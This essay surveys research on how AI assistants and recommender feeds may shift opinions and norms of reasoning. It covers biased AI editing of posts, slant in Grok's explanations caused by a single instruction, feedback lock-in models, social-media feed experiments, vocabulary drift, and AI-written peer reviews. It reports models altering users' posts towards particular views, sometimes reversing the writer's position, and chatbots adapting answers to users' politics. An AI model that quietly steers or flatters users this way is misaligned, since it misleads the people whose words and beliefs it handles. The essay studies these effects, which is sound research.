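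Other critics object to the aim of maximising consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that building a system for this aim may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never held that discussion should be organised around reaching consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe several opinions, so people may endorse it as a fair account of their remaining disagreement.

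But the participants never argued with each other. They sent their opinions and criticisms to the machine, so nobody had to answer an objection, defend a reason to someone who doubted it or put up with an irritating opponent. Even the people who read each other's opinions could only rate them. The experiments therefore show that AI mediation can bring people together better than silent reading does, but they don't compare it with conversation. A council could use such a system to find out what residents might accept and still need a meeting where residents question one another.

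Some residents might not take part at all. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of AI in public deliberation, describes a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would help run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. A mediator can't give extra weight to a minority's criticisms if the minority doesn't take part.

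## How could small individual effects grow across a society?

Many of the effects measured so far are small, such as the slight shift in opinion among readers of GPT-4o's historical summaries, and some mostly fade within months. They would matter little to a society if they stopped with the people who read the answers. But people pass on what they read, developers train new models on what people write, and people adjust their conduct to what they think others do. Any of these could enlarge a small effect. The evidence for this comes mostly from mathematical models, so the conclusions depend heavily on the models' assumptions.

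### Polishing a post

A resident who wants to post about rent control might write a rough draft and ask an assistant to improve it. LinkedIn offered a button to do this for more than two years before dropping it in 2026. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested whether such edits change the opinion a text expresses. They gave nine language models short posts and arguments on 13 contested topics and told the models to keep the user's voice and meaning. Software scored each text before and after editing, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), based on its similarity to texts that people had labelled for or against.

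When Google's Gemma 3 12B edited posts, it moved those about feminism, abortion and climate change towards support, and those about atheism towards opposition. The other models mostly did the same. If the edits had only made the wording livelier, the shifts would have roughly cancelled out, because the researchers used equal numbers of posts on each side. One writer remarked wryly that wanting a better world apparently makes a person ugly, and added the hashtag #feminist. A Llama model turned this into a declaration by someone "unapologetically beautiful", and the score rose from 0.70 to 0.97.

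The main analysis left out edits that reversed the writer's position, since few people would publish them. According to the scoring software, Qwen3 32B reversed 36 per cent of the posts against feminism but only 1 per cent of the posts in favour.

Some of this bias may be a tendency to make wording more cheerful. Gemma's edits made posts more favourable to both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, which is hard to explain as a political preference. The scoring software may also count politeness as support, because a hostile post without its insults looks more like a friendly one. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring may be inaccurate and suggest repeating the test with human participants. Asking models for their opinions wouldn't reliably reveal the bias, because their stated opinions were only moderately correlated with the direction of their edits and, on atheism, were opposite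 to it.

### What happens when everyone reads polished posts?

To study what such edits could do to a population, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of opinion in social networks, which Friedkin and Johnsen published in 1990. Everyone starts with an opinion between 0 and 1. In each round, people combine that initial opinion with what they read from their neighbours in the network:

new opinion = λ × initial opinion + (1 − λ) × average of neighbours' posts

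Here λ is stubbornness, the weight that people keep giving to their initial opinion. An AI edits every post before anyone reads it:

edited post = m × writer's opinion + (1 − m) × ν

The AI keeps a share *m* of the writer's opinion and replaces the rest with ν, the opinion it treats as neutral. If the population's average initial opinion is x₀, one round of editing shifts the average post by (1 − m)(ν − x₀), the one-off bias.

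The long-run shift is easiest to find if everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others. The shape of the network then makes no difference to the average opinion, x, which settles where another round would leave it unchanged:

x = λx₀ + (1 − λ)(mx + (1 − m)ν)

Subtracting x₀ from both sides gives:

x − x₀ = (1 − λ)(m(x − x₀) + (1 − m)(ν − x₀))

The last term contains the one-off bias. Collecting the terms in x − x₀, which is the long-run shift, gives:

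long-run shift = one-off bias × (1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

Suppose opinion on rent control averages 0.5, and an AI with a neutral point of 0.8 gives 80 per cent weight to each writer's opinion and 20 per cent to its neutral point. The neutral point is 0.3 above the average opinion, so the one-off bias is 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06.

| Stubbornness (λ) | Bias multiplied by | Long-run shift | Final average opinion |
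|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.52 |

The bias grows because the AI's edits shift people's opinions, people write their next posts from those shifted opinions, and the AI edits those posts too. With λ at 0.3, the average opinion rises from 0.50 to 0.54 in the first round, 0.57 in the second and 0.58 in the third. But stubborn people keep returning to their original opinions, and in this example the network shrinks the bias once λ exceeds about 0.44. The average opinion can never move past the AI's neutral point.

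Another simulation used a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with Gemma's measured edits in place of the simple formula. With 60 per cent of users relying on the AI, opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was largest when initial opinions were almost evenly balanced and the AI favoured the smaller side.

The figure of 8.9 is a maximum, and a large multiple can describe a small change. If λ is 0.1 and the AI preserves 99 per cent of each opinion, the formula multiplies the bias by about eight, yet the average moves by only 0.02. The researchers also chose the values of λ instead of estimating them from real users. The simulations make amplification plausible but can't show how much to expect.

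### One line in Grok's instructions

An AI can also explain a post to its readers after it is published. The social network X has an "Explain this post" button that readers can press to get background from Grok. Tsirtsis and colleagues took 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, used X's published instructions to request five explanations of each, and had another model classify the 1,170 claims Grok produced.

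For pro-choice posts, 35 per cent of Grok's claims supported the post's position and 10 per cent opposed it. For pro-life posts, most of the claims supported the position and 4 per cent opposed it. After statistical adjustment, Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a plausible range of 9 to 38 points.

The researchers removed the four guidelines in the instructions one at a time and found that only one caused the slant. It was an instruction to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", where "based" is internet slang for being unafraid to hold unpopular opinions. Without that guideline, Grok no longer favoured either side by a statistically significant amount.

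The audit covered one topic and posts from 2016, so it provides little evidence about Grok's explanations in general. It also measured which side the claims supported, not whether they were true. But the guideline doesn't mention abortion, and it includes an instruction to remain objective. A company could therefore unintentionally introduce a slant for every reader at once, and could remove it just as quickly.

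### When assistants learn from their users

The AI in the network model never changes, but developers keep training real models on people's writing and ratings, which earlier models may have influenced. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this feedback loop could cause "lock-in", in which a population settles permanently on a false belief.

Their argument depends on people counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the tenant guesses that rent control cuts supply by 30 per cent and tells her assistant. Her guess helps shape the assistant's next version, which gives her a similar figure. She takes this as independent confirmation, becomes more confident and tells the assistant again.

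In the mathematical version, every user gets a fresh but imprecise measurement of the truth in each round. The AI pools everyone's beliefs and reports the result back to them. Trust is the weight that one party gives to another's evidence, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means counting it as fully as one's own. Whether the group finds the truth depends on this product:

number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI

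Each trip around the loop multiplies the weight of old evidence by this number. At 0.9, the repeats shrink toward zero, each piece of evidence counts about ten times in total, and new measurements eventually correct early mistakes. At 1.1, old evidence gains weight faster than new evidence arrives, so the group becomes more and more certain of a wrong answer. With 100 users, the product passes 1 once the AI and its users each give the other a weight above 0.1.

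Even hundreds of millions of users may not make that easy to reach, because the AI's trust in each user may fall as their number grows. If it averages 100 users' views instead of adding up their evidence, its trust in each is effectively one-hundredth, so the product equals the users' trust in the AI. Lock-in then requires people to trust the AI more than themselves. Some participants in the experiments on film details behaved as if they did, but they had little evidence of their own about the answers. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give each voice less weight in a larger group, and that fact-checking works against lock-in.

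They then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model playing members of the public and another copy playing an expert who summarised their views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. This is weak evidence about people. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites assessments that language models are inconsistent and biased when they play people in social simulations.

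The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations from a website that offered free ChatGPT access, and measured the variety of concepts in what users wrote. On moral, political and religious subjects, variety fell over time among GPT-4's users but rose among GPT-3.5's. The trend turned downward at each of the three model updates they could examine, as the hypothesis predicts. But in a stricter analysis of the most active users, only two of six measures fell by a statistically significant amount. Updates may also change which tasks people bring to a model, and people who use a narrower range of concepts don't necessarily hold false beliefs. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

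In a related model, the danger comes from retraining an AI too quickly. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares what a population comes to believe with what it would believe if it pooled everyone's information perfectly. An AI that updates slowly can bring the population closer to that ideal under a wide range of conditions. If it updates too quickly, it learns mostly from beliefs it has just influenced, and no way of weighting groups in its training data reliably improves what the population believes. Giving more weight to a minority's views can correct the majority's dominance when the two groups mix a fair amount, but can distort beliefs when they are highly segregated.

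### One shared assistant or one each?

If the problem is that everyone learns from the same assistant, a natural remedy is to give each person a different one. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) compares a shared assistant that never changes, a shared one that learns from all its users, and personalised ones that learn partly from their own user. Its model covers writing style, not opinions or reasoning.

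Writers in the model move some way from their preferred style towards the assistant's. If *c* is how far they move and *r* is how personalised the assistant's learning is, both on a scale from 0 to 1, the share of the original difference between two writers that survives is:

(1 − c) ÷ (1 − rc)

When *c* is 0.8 and nothing is personalised, writers keep 20 per cent of their differences. They keep 33 per cent when learning is half personalised, and all of them when it is fully personalised, because each assistant then ends up writing like its user. In simulations with 100 writers, the measure of diversity tripled from 0.057 to 0.171 between no personalisation and full personalisation. These simulations were not calibrated to real writing, so only the direction of the change is informative.

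If everyone conforms to a shared assistant to the same degree, retraining it on its users' writing brings the common style closer to what they prefer, but they end up no more alike than they would if it were never retrained. Feedback between people and models therefore doesn't always reduce variety further.

Thejaswi and colleagues also show why people might conform more than is good for them. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that writers give a weight of 3 to sounding standard, 1 to keeping their own style and 1 to standing out from others. Each will move two-thirds of the way to the assistant's style, though all would be better off stopping halfway. They go too far because each ignores how keeping a distinctive style helps others stand out. If people don't value standing out, this loss disappears and the shared style is simply convenient.

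Personalised assistants would preserve a variety of views without necessarily correcting anyone's mistakes. Qiu and colleagues point out that personalisation only replaces one echo chamber for everybody with one for each user, and in their model a single user and her assistant are enough to lock in a false belief. Two neighbours with opposite misconceptions about rent control would go on disagreeing, but neither would learn anything from an assistant that repeats her own view.

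Work by Acemoglu and colleagues suggests that specialized AI assistants may serve a society better than one global assistant. In their model, learning reliably improves when each source draws on a particular community or on people who know a particular topic, as a local newspaper does. Replacing those sources with one global AI makes learning worse on at least one topic. A housing assistant that learned from tenants, landlords and builders would still expose each group to what the others know, and its mistakes wouldn't spread to medical advice.

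### From a habit to an expectation

These models describe opinions and styles, but a norm of reasoning also depends on what people expect of each other. *Bad social norms rather than bad believers*, which applies research on social norms to how people form beliefs, predicts that changing people's private preferences won't be enough to change bad beliefs if a norm supports those beliefs. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* describes a similar problem of collective action, in which people may all have reasons to change but still wait because going first would put them at a disadvantage. Shared expectations could also protect a good norm. Many residents might privately prefer to stop explaining their figures but continue to explain them because they expect their neighbours to object if they stop.

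Such a norm can hold for a long time and then collapse suddenly. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold model shows how. Suppose each of 100 residents will answer a challenge with "the assistant told me" once enough others have done so. The first resident needs no one else to have done it, the second needs one other person, the third needs two, and so on up to 99. Each resident who does it prompts the next, until all 100 do it. But if the second resident needs two predecessors instead of one, the process stops after the first. The two groups have almost identical attitudes, so a survey of private opinion could easily miss the difference.

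*A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* finds similar jumps when people respond only to those they are connected to. In its simulations, participation rose sharply when roughly 15 to 22 per cent of people acted regardless of what others did, provided that at least about half the population was open to joining. Reversing the jump also took a larger change than causing it. If the same is true of checking sources, returning assistant use to its earlier level might not restore the old norm.

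*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiment on tipping points. The researchers put 194 people into ten online groups and repeatedly paired members at random to name a face in a photograph. Pairs earned money if they chose the same name and lost money if they didn't, so each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people instructed to insist on a different name. When these newcomers made up less than 25 per cent of a group, an average of only 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name at the end. When they made up 25 per cent or more, most of the others switched. In one pair of groups, the new name caught on in one and failed in the other, although the successful group had only one more newcomer.

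Centola and colleagues stress that 25 per cent isn't a universal threshold. *Multistability, intermittency, and hybrid transitions in social contagion models on hypergraphs* cites studies that put the threshold between 10 and 40 per cent, and evidence from changes in English and Spanish usage that it can be as low as 0.3 per cent. The norm of giving reasons also differs from a name for a face, which is a convention nobody is tempted to break. Undermining that norm might therefore take a smaller minority than restoring it.

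Like the insistent minority, an assistant can give the same answer however many people disagree. But residents don't seek its approval or fear its gossip, so it seems more likely to affect a norm through the people who use it, and only if others notice what they do. If a tenant privately asks an assistant and then explains the figure in her own words, her neighbours have no reason to think that standards have changed.

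### When does a regular pattern become a rule?

*Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) proposes a way to tell when a pattern from AI text has become a norm. It describes "recursive semantic normalization", in which people reuse a model's wording and so change the language that everyone encounters next. This can happen even if nobody retrains a model. The process can involve single words, the way people frame a question, or the inferences they treat as acceptable.

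They count a pattern as a norm once people correct those who depart from it or expect it of each other, or once institutions write it into templates and rules. Their example is teachers who use an assistant to phrase their feedback. At first the phrases are just common. Then the teachers put them into the marking scheme, students come to expect them, and an essay that does things differently loses marks. This can happen without anyone in the school knowing that the phrases came from an AI.

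The second sign matches Bicchieri's account most closely. The third may matter most in practice, because a marking scheme can still require a pattern after the teachers who liked it have left. A council could also make an assistant's usual format compulsory by asking residents to summarise "the evidence on both sides" on its comment form.

Liapis and Panagopoulos also argue that a small but steady uptake can add up. If an assistant's stock phrases replaced 2 per cent of a field's remaining original phrases each month, and none ever changed back, about half of the originals would be gone after 35 months. They present the theory as a framework for research and don't claim that such a norm has already formed. They also insist on comparing any change with what would have happened without AI, since language and standards change anyway.

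### What could stop the growth?

The network model assumes that the AI's bias stays constant, but developers often replace models, and the Grok audit shows that a single line of instructions can affect that bias. Opposite biases would also offset each other. If half the posts went through an AI with a neutral point of 0.8 and half through one with a neutral point of 0.2, the average in the worked example would stay at 0.5. However, Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different companies mostly lean the same way.

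Removing the bias would also undo most of the shift fairly quickly. With λ at 0.3 and no more AI edits, the shift would shrink by 30 per cent each round, leaving less than a fifth after five rounds. This is because people return to their initial opinions, which are fixed in the model. Lock-in is a different prediction, because it depends on people losing track of where their evidence came from.

But initial opinions can change from one generation to the next. Suppose each generation starts from the average opinion the previous one reached. In the worked example, with λ at 0.3, the average would rise from 0.5 to about 0.6 in the first generation and 0.7 by the third. Stubbornness slows the change but no longer prevents it, because each generation holds on to an opinion the AI has already influenced.

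The model also leaves out backlash. Its readers take every edited post at face value, whereas the Americans who were warned that ChatGPT was biased against their side became harder to persuade. Writers may resist too. The use of "delve" in scientific abstracts fell markedly after commentators identified it as a word ChatGPT used often, which Liapis and Panagopoulos cite as a possible sign that authors were avoiding it. A conspicuous word is easy to avoid, but writers may not notice when an edit makes their post slightly more favourable to rent control.

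Rival sources could weaken the effect considerably. If only a tenth of the posts in the worked example passed through the AI, the long-run shift at λ = 0.3 would be about 0.01 instead of 0.10. If everyone used the AI and people were easily swayed, with λ at 0.1, the shift would be 0.19, but it would fall to 0.10 if they took a fifth of their outside influence from a newspaper that stayed at 0.5. The newspaper would have to form its view independently, and it would offer less protection if its reporters put their drafts through the same assistant.

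## What did recommender systems show about the same worry?

The worry about AI assistants most closely resembles an earlier one about social media feeds. The software behind a feed, called a recommender system, chooses and ranks what each user sees, so it can change what millions of people read without writing anything, true or false. People have worried about this for well over a decade, so researchers have had time to test the early predictions on real users.

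The best-known prediction was the "filter bubble", a term the activist Eli Pariser popularised in 2011. In a filter bubble, a feed learns what a person likes and shows her more of it, until she rarely sees an opposing view. In a related idea, the "rabbit hole", each recommendation is a little more extreme than the last. Critics expected both to polarise people's opinions.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, measured how much of what active adult users in the United States saw on Facebook in the summer of 2020 came from like-minded sources. The median user got 50.4 per cent of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7 per cent from those on the other side. But only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Politics and news each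 made up about 7 per cent of what the median user saw, so most of the content wasn't political. People also tend to befriend people like themselves offline, which would make a feed lopsided whatever the software did.

### Turning the algorithm down

Nyhan and colleagues then had Facebook demote like-minded sources for a random half of 23,377 users for three months around the 2020 presidential election. Those sources made up 36.2 per cent of these users' feeds, compared with 53.7 per cent for the other half. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, including affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The study could have detected a change in affective polarization as small as a fiftieth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

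Opposing views filled less than half of the gap, and sources with no clear leaning filled the rest. People were also more likely to react to or comment on the like-minded posts they still saw.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a companion experiment that replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with feeds that showed the newest posts first. People spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political knowledge and polarization didn't change significantly over the three months.

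In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to create a filter bubble on a site that looked like YouTube and used its real recommendations. Across four experiments, 8,883 people watched videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, people chose what to watch next from four videos. A slanted version of the site offered three videos from the same side as the last one and one from the other side, while a balanced version offered two of each. The slanted version changed what people watched but had no detectable polarizing effect. In the fourth experiment, videos of increasing extremity also had no detectable polarizing effect compared with videos of constant extremity. The sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and the results can't rule out an effect from years of viewing or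 on a small group of vulnerable people.

### Turning it on

The Facebook experiments removed features that people had used for years. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested the effect of adding one. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to use either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some of them.

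| Change in percentage points | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the middle column were statistically significant, and none in the last column were. The algorithm showed people more posts by political activists and less than half as many from news organisations. Some people began to follow conservative activists they found this way, and those accounts would stay in their feed if they later went back to a chronological one. Switching an algorithm off therefore doesn't undo the effects of switching it on, which may be why the Facebook experiments found so little.

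Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from those who kept the default, perhaps in how much they like to control what they read, and may respond differently to the same posts. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for age, education and other measured traits, but this can't rule out unmeasured differences. The group that switched the algorithm off was about three times as large as the group that switched it on, so sample size doesn't explain the asymmetry. Neither switch changed affective polarization.

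### What keeps people scrolling

Most feeds rank posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks, replies and time spent looking. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied which posts this favors in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed, then asked the users about both sets.

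The tweets the algorithm picked expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Yet users didn't prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked. A feed the researchers built from tweets that people said they valued was less angry and less hostile, but it may have contained more posts that readers already agreed with.

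Reducing this hostility seems to affect how people feel, but only slightly. In a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues moved posts that expressed partisan hostility or contempt for democracy up or down users' feeds (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). This changed the gap between users' feelings towards the two parties by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

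In the longest test, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 election. Five versions of the feed promoted content such as compassionate posts, posts that both parties' supporters might value, or reliable news. Together, they narrowed the gap in feelings by about 1.5 points, which would reverse about two and a half years of the long-run American trend.

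That result was only just statistically significant, and the researchers tested ten main outcomes, so chance could have contributed. But the effect was in the same direction for all five feeds, and its size is close to what Piccardi and colleagues found. The new feeds didn't improve people's knowledge of the news, even when up to 15 per cent of a feed was news. People liked some of them less, although they spent about 20 seconds a day longer on X.

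### What a trial on one person at a time can miss

All these experiments changed what some scattered individuals saw, but not what the people around them saw. This works well for measuring how a feed affects its reader, but it could easily miss a change in a norm, because a norm depends on what people expect of each other.

Suppose a feed makes people in a city less willing to give reasons when they argue. Each resident's willingness, on a scale from 0 to 100, might be:

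willingness = 60 − a × (own use) − b × (share of others who use it)

Own use is 1 for people who read the feed and 0 for people who don't. The effect of reading it oneself is *a*, and the effect of living among people who read it is *b*. If *a* is 1, *b* is 20 and everyone reads the feed, willingness falls from 60 to 39. Suppose a researcher then takes 500 of the city's million residents off the feed. Their willingness rises only to about 40, because almost everyone they argue with still reads it. The researcher reports an effect of 1 point, although the feed has lowered willingness across the city by 21 points.

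The trial would find the same 1 point if *b* were zero and the feed had done the city almost no harm. A small effect therefore doesn't rule out a large change in a norm, but it isn't evidence of one either. Other people's use could even have the opposite effect, if watching strangers quarrel online made residents argue more carefully.

The studies also measured mostly opinions and feelings, and none measured whether people expect reasons from each other. Stray and colleagues came closest to measuring an expectation when they asked people how much support they thought there was for partisan violence. The new feeds had no detectable effect on the answers.

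### Eight charts from the same songs

To measure the effect of other people's behaviour, researchers have to compare whole groups. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They set up a website where 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

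Every count was accurate, and every world started from zero with the same songs. In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than among people who chose independently. Different songs also did well in different worlds. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity. The best songs, judged by the independent visitors' choices, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

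An experiment on one visitor at a time would have missed most of this. Hiding the download counts from one person might have changed what she downloaded, but the chart would have looked much the same. The average number of downloads can also be misleading. In the first experiment, it was 1.2 songs for people who saw the counts and 1.1 for people who didn't, even though the counts changed which bands succeeded.

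Salganik and colleagues point out that we only see one history, and that its winners look predictable afterwards. Claims about public debate have the same problem, because nobody can observe how the past fifteen years would have gone without feeds. A norm might also depend on chance events early on, since the first people to speak show later arrivals what is normal. But choosing a song is mostly a matter of taste, and nobody on the website could criticise anyone else's choice.

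### Did feeds change a whole society?

The economist Tom Cunningham (2023) tried to estimate how much the Facebook experiments could have missed. Affective polarization in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations in 40 years, and the experiments found effects smaller than 0.03. But the experiments cut each participant's exposure to political content on Facebook by roughly 15 per cent, for about six weeks before the surveys, and didn't change what participants' friends and family saw. Cunningham guesses that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such an experiment would measure. An effect of 0.03 would then become 0.3 to 0.6, a large part of the rise.

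He still doubts that social media caused most of it. Polarization had been growing for 20 years before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012 it grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet, and it didn't rise consistently in other countries as they went online. Cable television and talk radio also carry a lot of partisan material. His multiplier is a rough guess, but he took a useful second step. After showing that the experiments couldn't rule out a large effect, he looked for other evidence of whether there was one. Anyone who argues that assistants have changed norms would need to do the same.

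### Software that learns from its own effects

Recommender systems learn from choices they have already influenced, much as assistants may learn from text that earlier assistants helped to write. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated this loop in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), using communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed. They measured how alike two users were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one of them had chosen. Two people who each watch ten films, five of them the same, score 5 ÷ 15, or a third.

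When the system learned from users' behaviour only once, they became slightly more alike for a while and then drifted back. When it kept retraining, every method except random recommendation made users more alike than ideal recommendations would have, with no matching gain in their enjoyment of their choices. The users who benefited least tended to be those the system had pushed closest to the user most like them. In a preliminary test, correcting the data for the influence of the system's recommendations made users less alike and improved their choices.

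The simulation shows that behaviour can converge even when tastes don't change, but it can't show how large the effect is on a real platform.

### A feed of voices and a single answer

A feed selects from what people have said, so it also gives its readers an impression of other people. Milli and colleagues cite a theory by Brady and colleagues that ranking by engagement exploits people's interest in moral and emotional content and distorts their picture of each other. This could change norms directly, because someone who mostly sees the angriest posts may conclude that people now argue angrily, and may stop expecting anything better.

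An assistant writes a single answer and usually gives it in private, so a tenant who asks about rent control learns little about how her neighbours argue. That makes this route much weaker for assistants. The exception is X, where people publicly ask Grok to settle arguments. In *Pro-social media*, Matthews describes users asking it whether a woman shot dead by an immigration officer in Minneapolis had been trying to run him over. Grok answered that she had not, which annoyed many conservatives in the thread. Onlookers saw people using an assistant to settle a dispute, and they may come to expect that in other arguments.

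Matthews argues that feeds are a "diverging" medium because they give each person a different picture of the world, while assistants are a "converging" one because they behave much the same for everybody until a user gives them context. This is close to the claim that chatbots moderate opinion. He compares assistants to American network television. In the mid-1960s, 90 per cent of the sets in use at dinner time were tuned to one of three newscasts, which gave the country a shared but narrow picture of events. In 1961, for example, CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses.

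His main doubt is about sycophancy, and the audits in which chatbots adapted their answers to a user's politics give it some support. But the contrast still suggests that researchers who look for filter bubbles among assistant users, by checking whether people are drifting apart, could miss the more likely problem, which is that people are becoming more alike. In the music experiment, different songs won in different worlds. If listeners in all eight worlds had asked the same assistant what to listen to, the same few songs would probably have won in every one, and success would have been just as unequal but easy to predict.

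People also ask an assistant for its answer, whereas a feed shows them posts they did not request, most of which are not about politics. If 7 per cent of a feed is political, halving that share changes little of what a person reads. Someone who asks an assistant about rent control gets an answer entirely about rent control, when she wants to know about it. The small effects of feeds are therefore a poor guide to how much a single answer can persuade. The persuasion experiments with chatbots are a better guide, though the researchers had told those models which side to argue for.

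Other lessons from recommender systems apply better to assistants. Large changes in what people saw have repeatedly produced small changes in what they thought, so a slant in an assistant's output is weak evidence of an effect on its users. Asking people what they want is also a limited remedy. Ranking Twitter's feed by what users said they wanted made it less hostile but possibly more congenial to their existing views, and people who try a flattering chatbot often say they prefer it.

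The experiment on X matters most for anyone planning a similar trial of assistants. Taking an assistant away from people who have used it for two years might change nothing, because they would keep the opinions and habits they had formed with it, just as X users kept following the same accounts. A better test would introduce assistants to whole groups, such as some of a region's schools or councils, and compare them with similar groups that go without, but groups that don't already use assistants are getting harder to find.

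## Have standards for judging reasoning already changed anywhere?

Without trials on whole groups, the best place to look for a changed norm is a community that records how it judges reasoning. Scientists do this, because they review each other's papers in writing and publish their rules for reviewing. They might pick up an assistant's habits without deciding to, or they might notice a problem and adopt a new rule. So far there is little evidence of unnoticed change, but theoretical computer scientists adopted new rules in 2026 because of AI.

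### "Delve" in conversation

Much of the evidence for drift concerns vocabulary, which is easy to count. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tracked words that ChatGPT favours, and the study was later extended to 737,083 hours of unscripted podcasts up to April 2026. People speaking without a script have to produce their own words and can't paste in an assistant's, as a writer can.

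For each word, the researchers built a comparison from words that ChatGPT doesn't favour but whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, science and technology podcasts used "delve" about 44 per cent more than the comparison predicted. Business podcasts used it 31 per cent more, while sports podcasts showed no rise. By early 2026, use of "delve" had fallen below its comparison, after the media had made the word notorious and OpenAI's newer models had largely stopped using it. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained elevated.

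Yakura and colleagues also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. People copy each other's words about as readily as these players copied the chatbot's.

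Written news shows a similar rise. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had an OpenAI model finish news sentences from 2020 and 2021, and picked out the 20 words in each language that the model most overused compared with the original endings. By 2023–24 those words had become more common in 26 of the 34 languages. Their use rose by an average of 15.1 per cent, while use of comparison words fell by 4.5 per cent. The results ranged from a rise of 89 per cent in Romanian to a fall of 33 per cent in Persian. Juzek doesn't claim that AI caused the change. Some of the words were already becoming more common, and the mix of news sites in the data may have changed from year to year. AI may also have written some of the later sentences, in which case journalists' own habits need not have changed.

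Even if AI caused all of this, it would be little evidence that reasoning has changed. Someone who says "let's delve into the figures" instead of "let's look at the figures" has the same figures and the same duty to explain them. On Kaggle, code became more alike after ChatGPT's release with no detectable change in the methods behind it, and the same could easily be true of speech. People also don't lose standing for failing to say "meticulous", so the spread of such words doesn't involve a norm in Bicchieri's sense.

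The decline of "delve" comes closer to showing a change in standards. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people avoid words that mark them as AI users, which would mean they expect others to think less of them. But that expectation is about how people sound rather than how they reason. A better test would be to count how often people ask "how do you know?" and track what happens to speakers who have no answer.

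### A fifth of the reviews

Peer review is closer to the question, because reviewers judge other people's reasoning. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main conferences in AI research, publishes its reviews. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that detection software classed 15,899 of the reviews for the 2026 meeting, or 21 per cent, as fully AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in more than half. ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI for spelling and grammar, but having it write a whole review probably broke the conference's code of ethics. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) had estimated that AI wrote or substantially modified between 6.5 and 16.9 per cent of the review text at four earlier AI conferences. That estimate is a share of text rather than of reviews, so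 the two studies can't be combined to give a growth rate.

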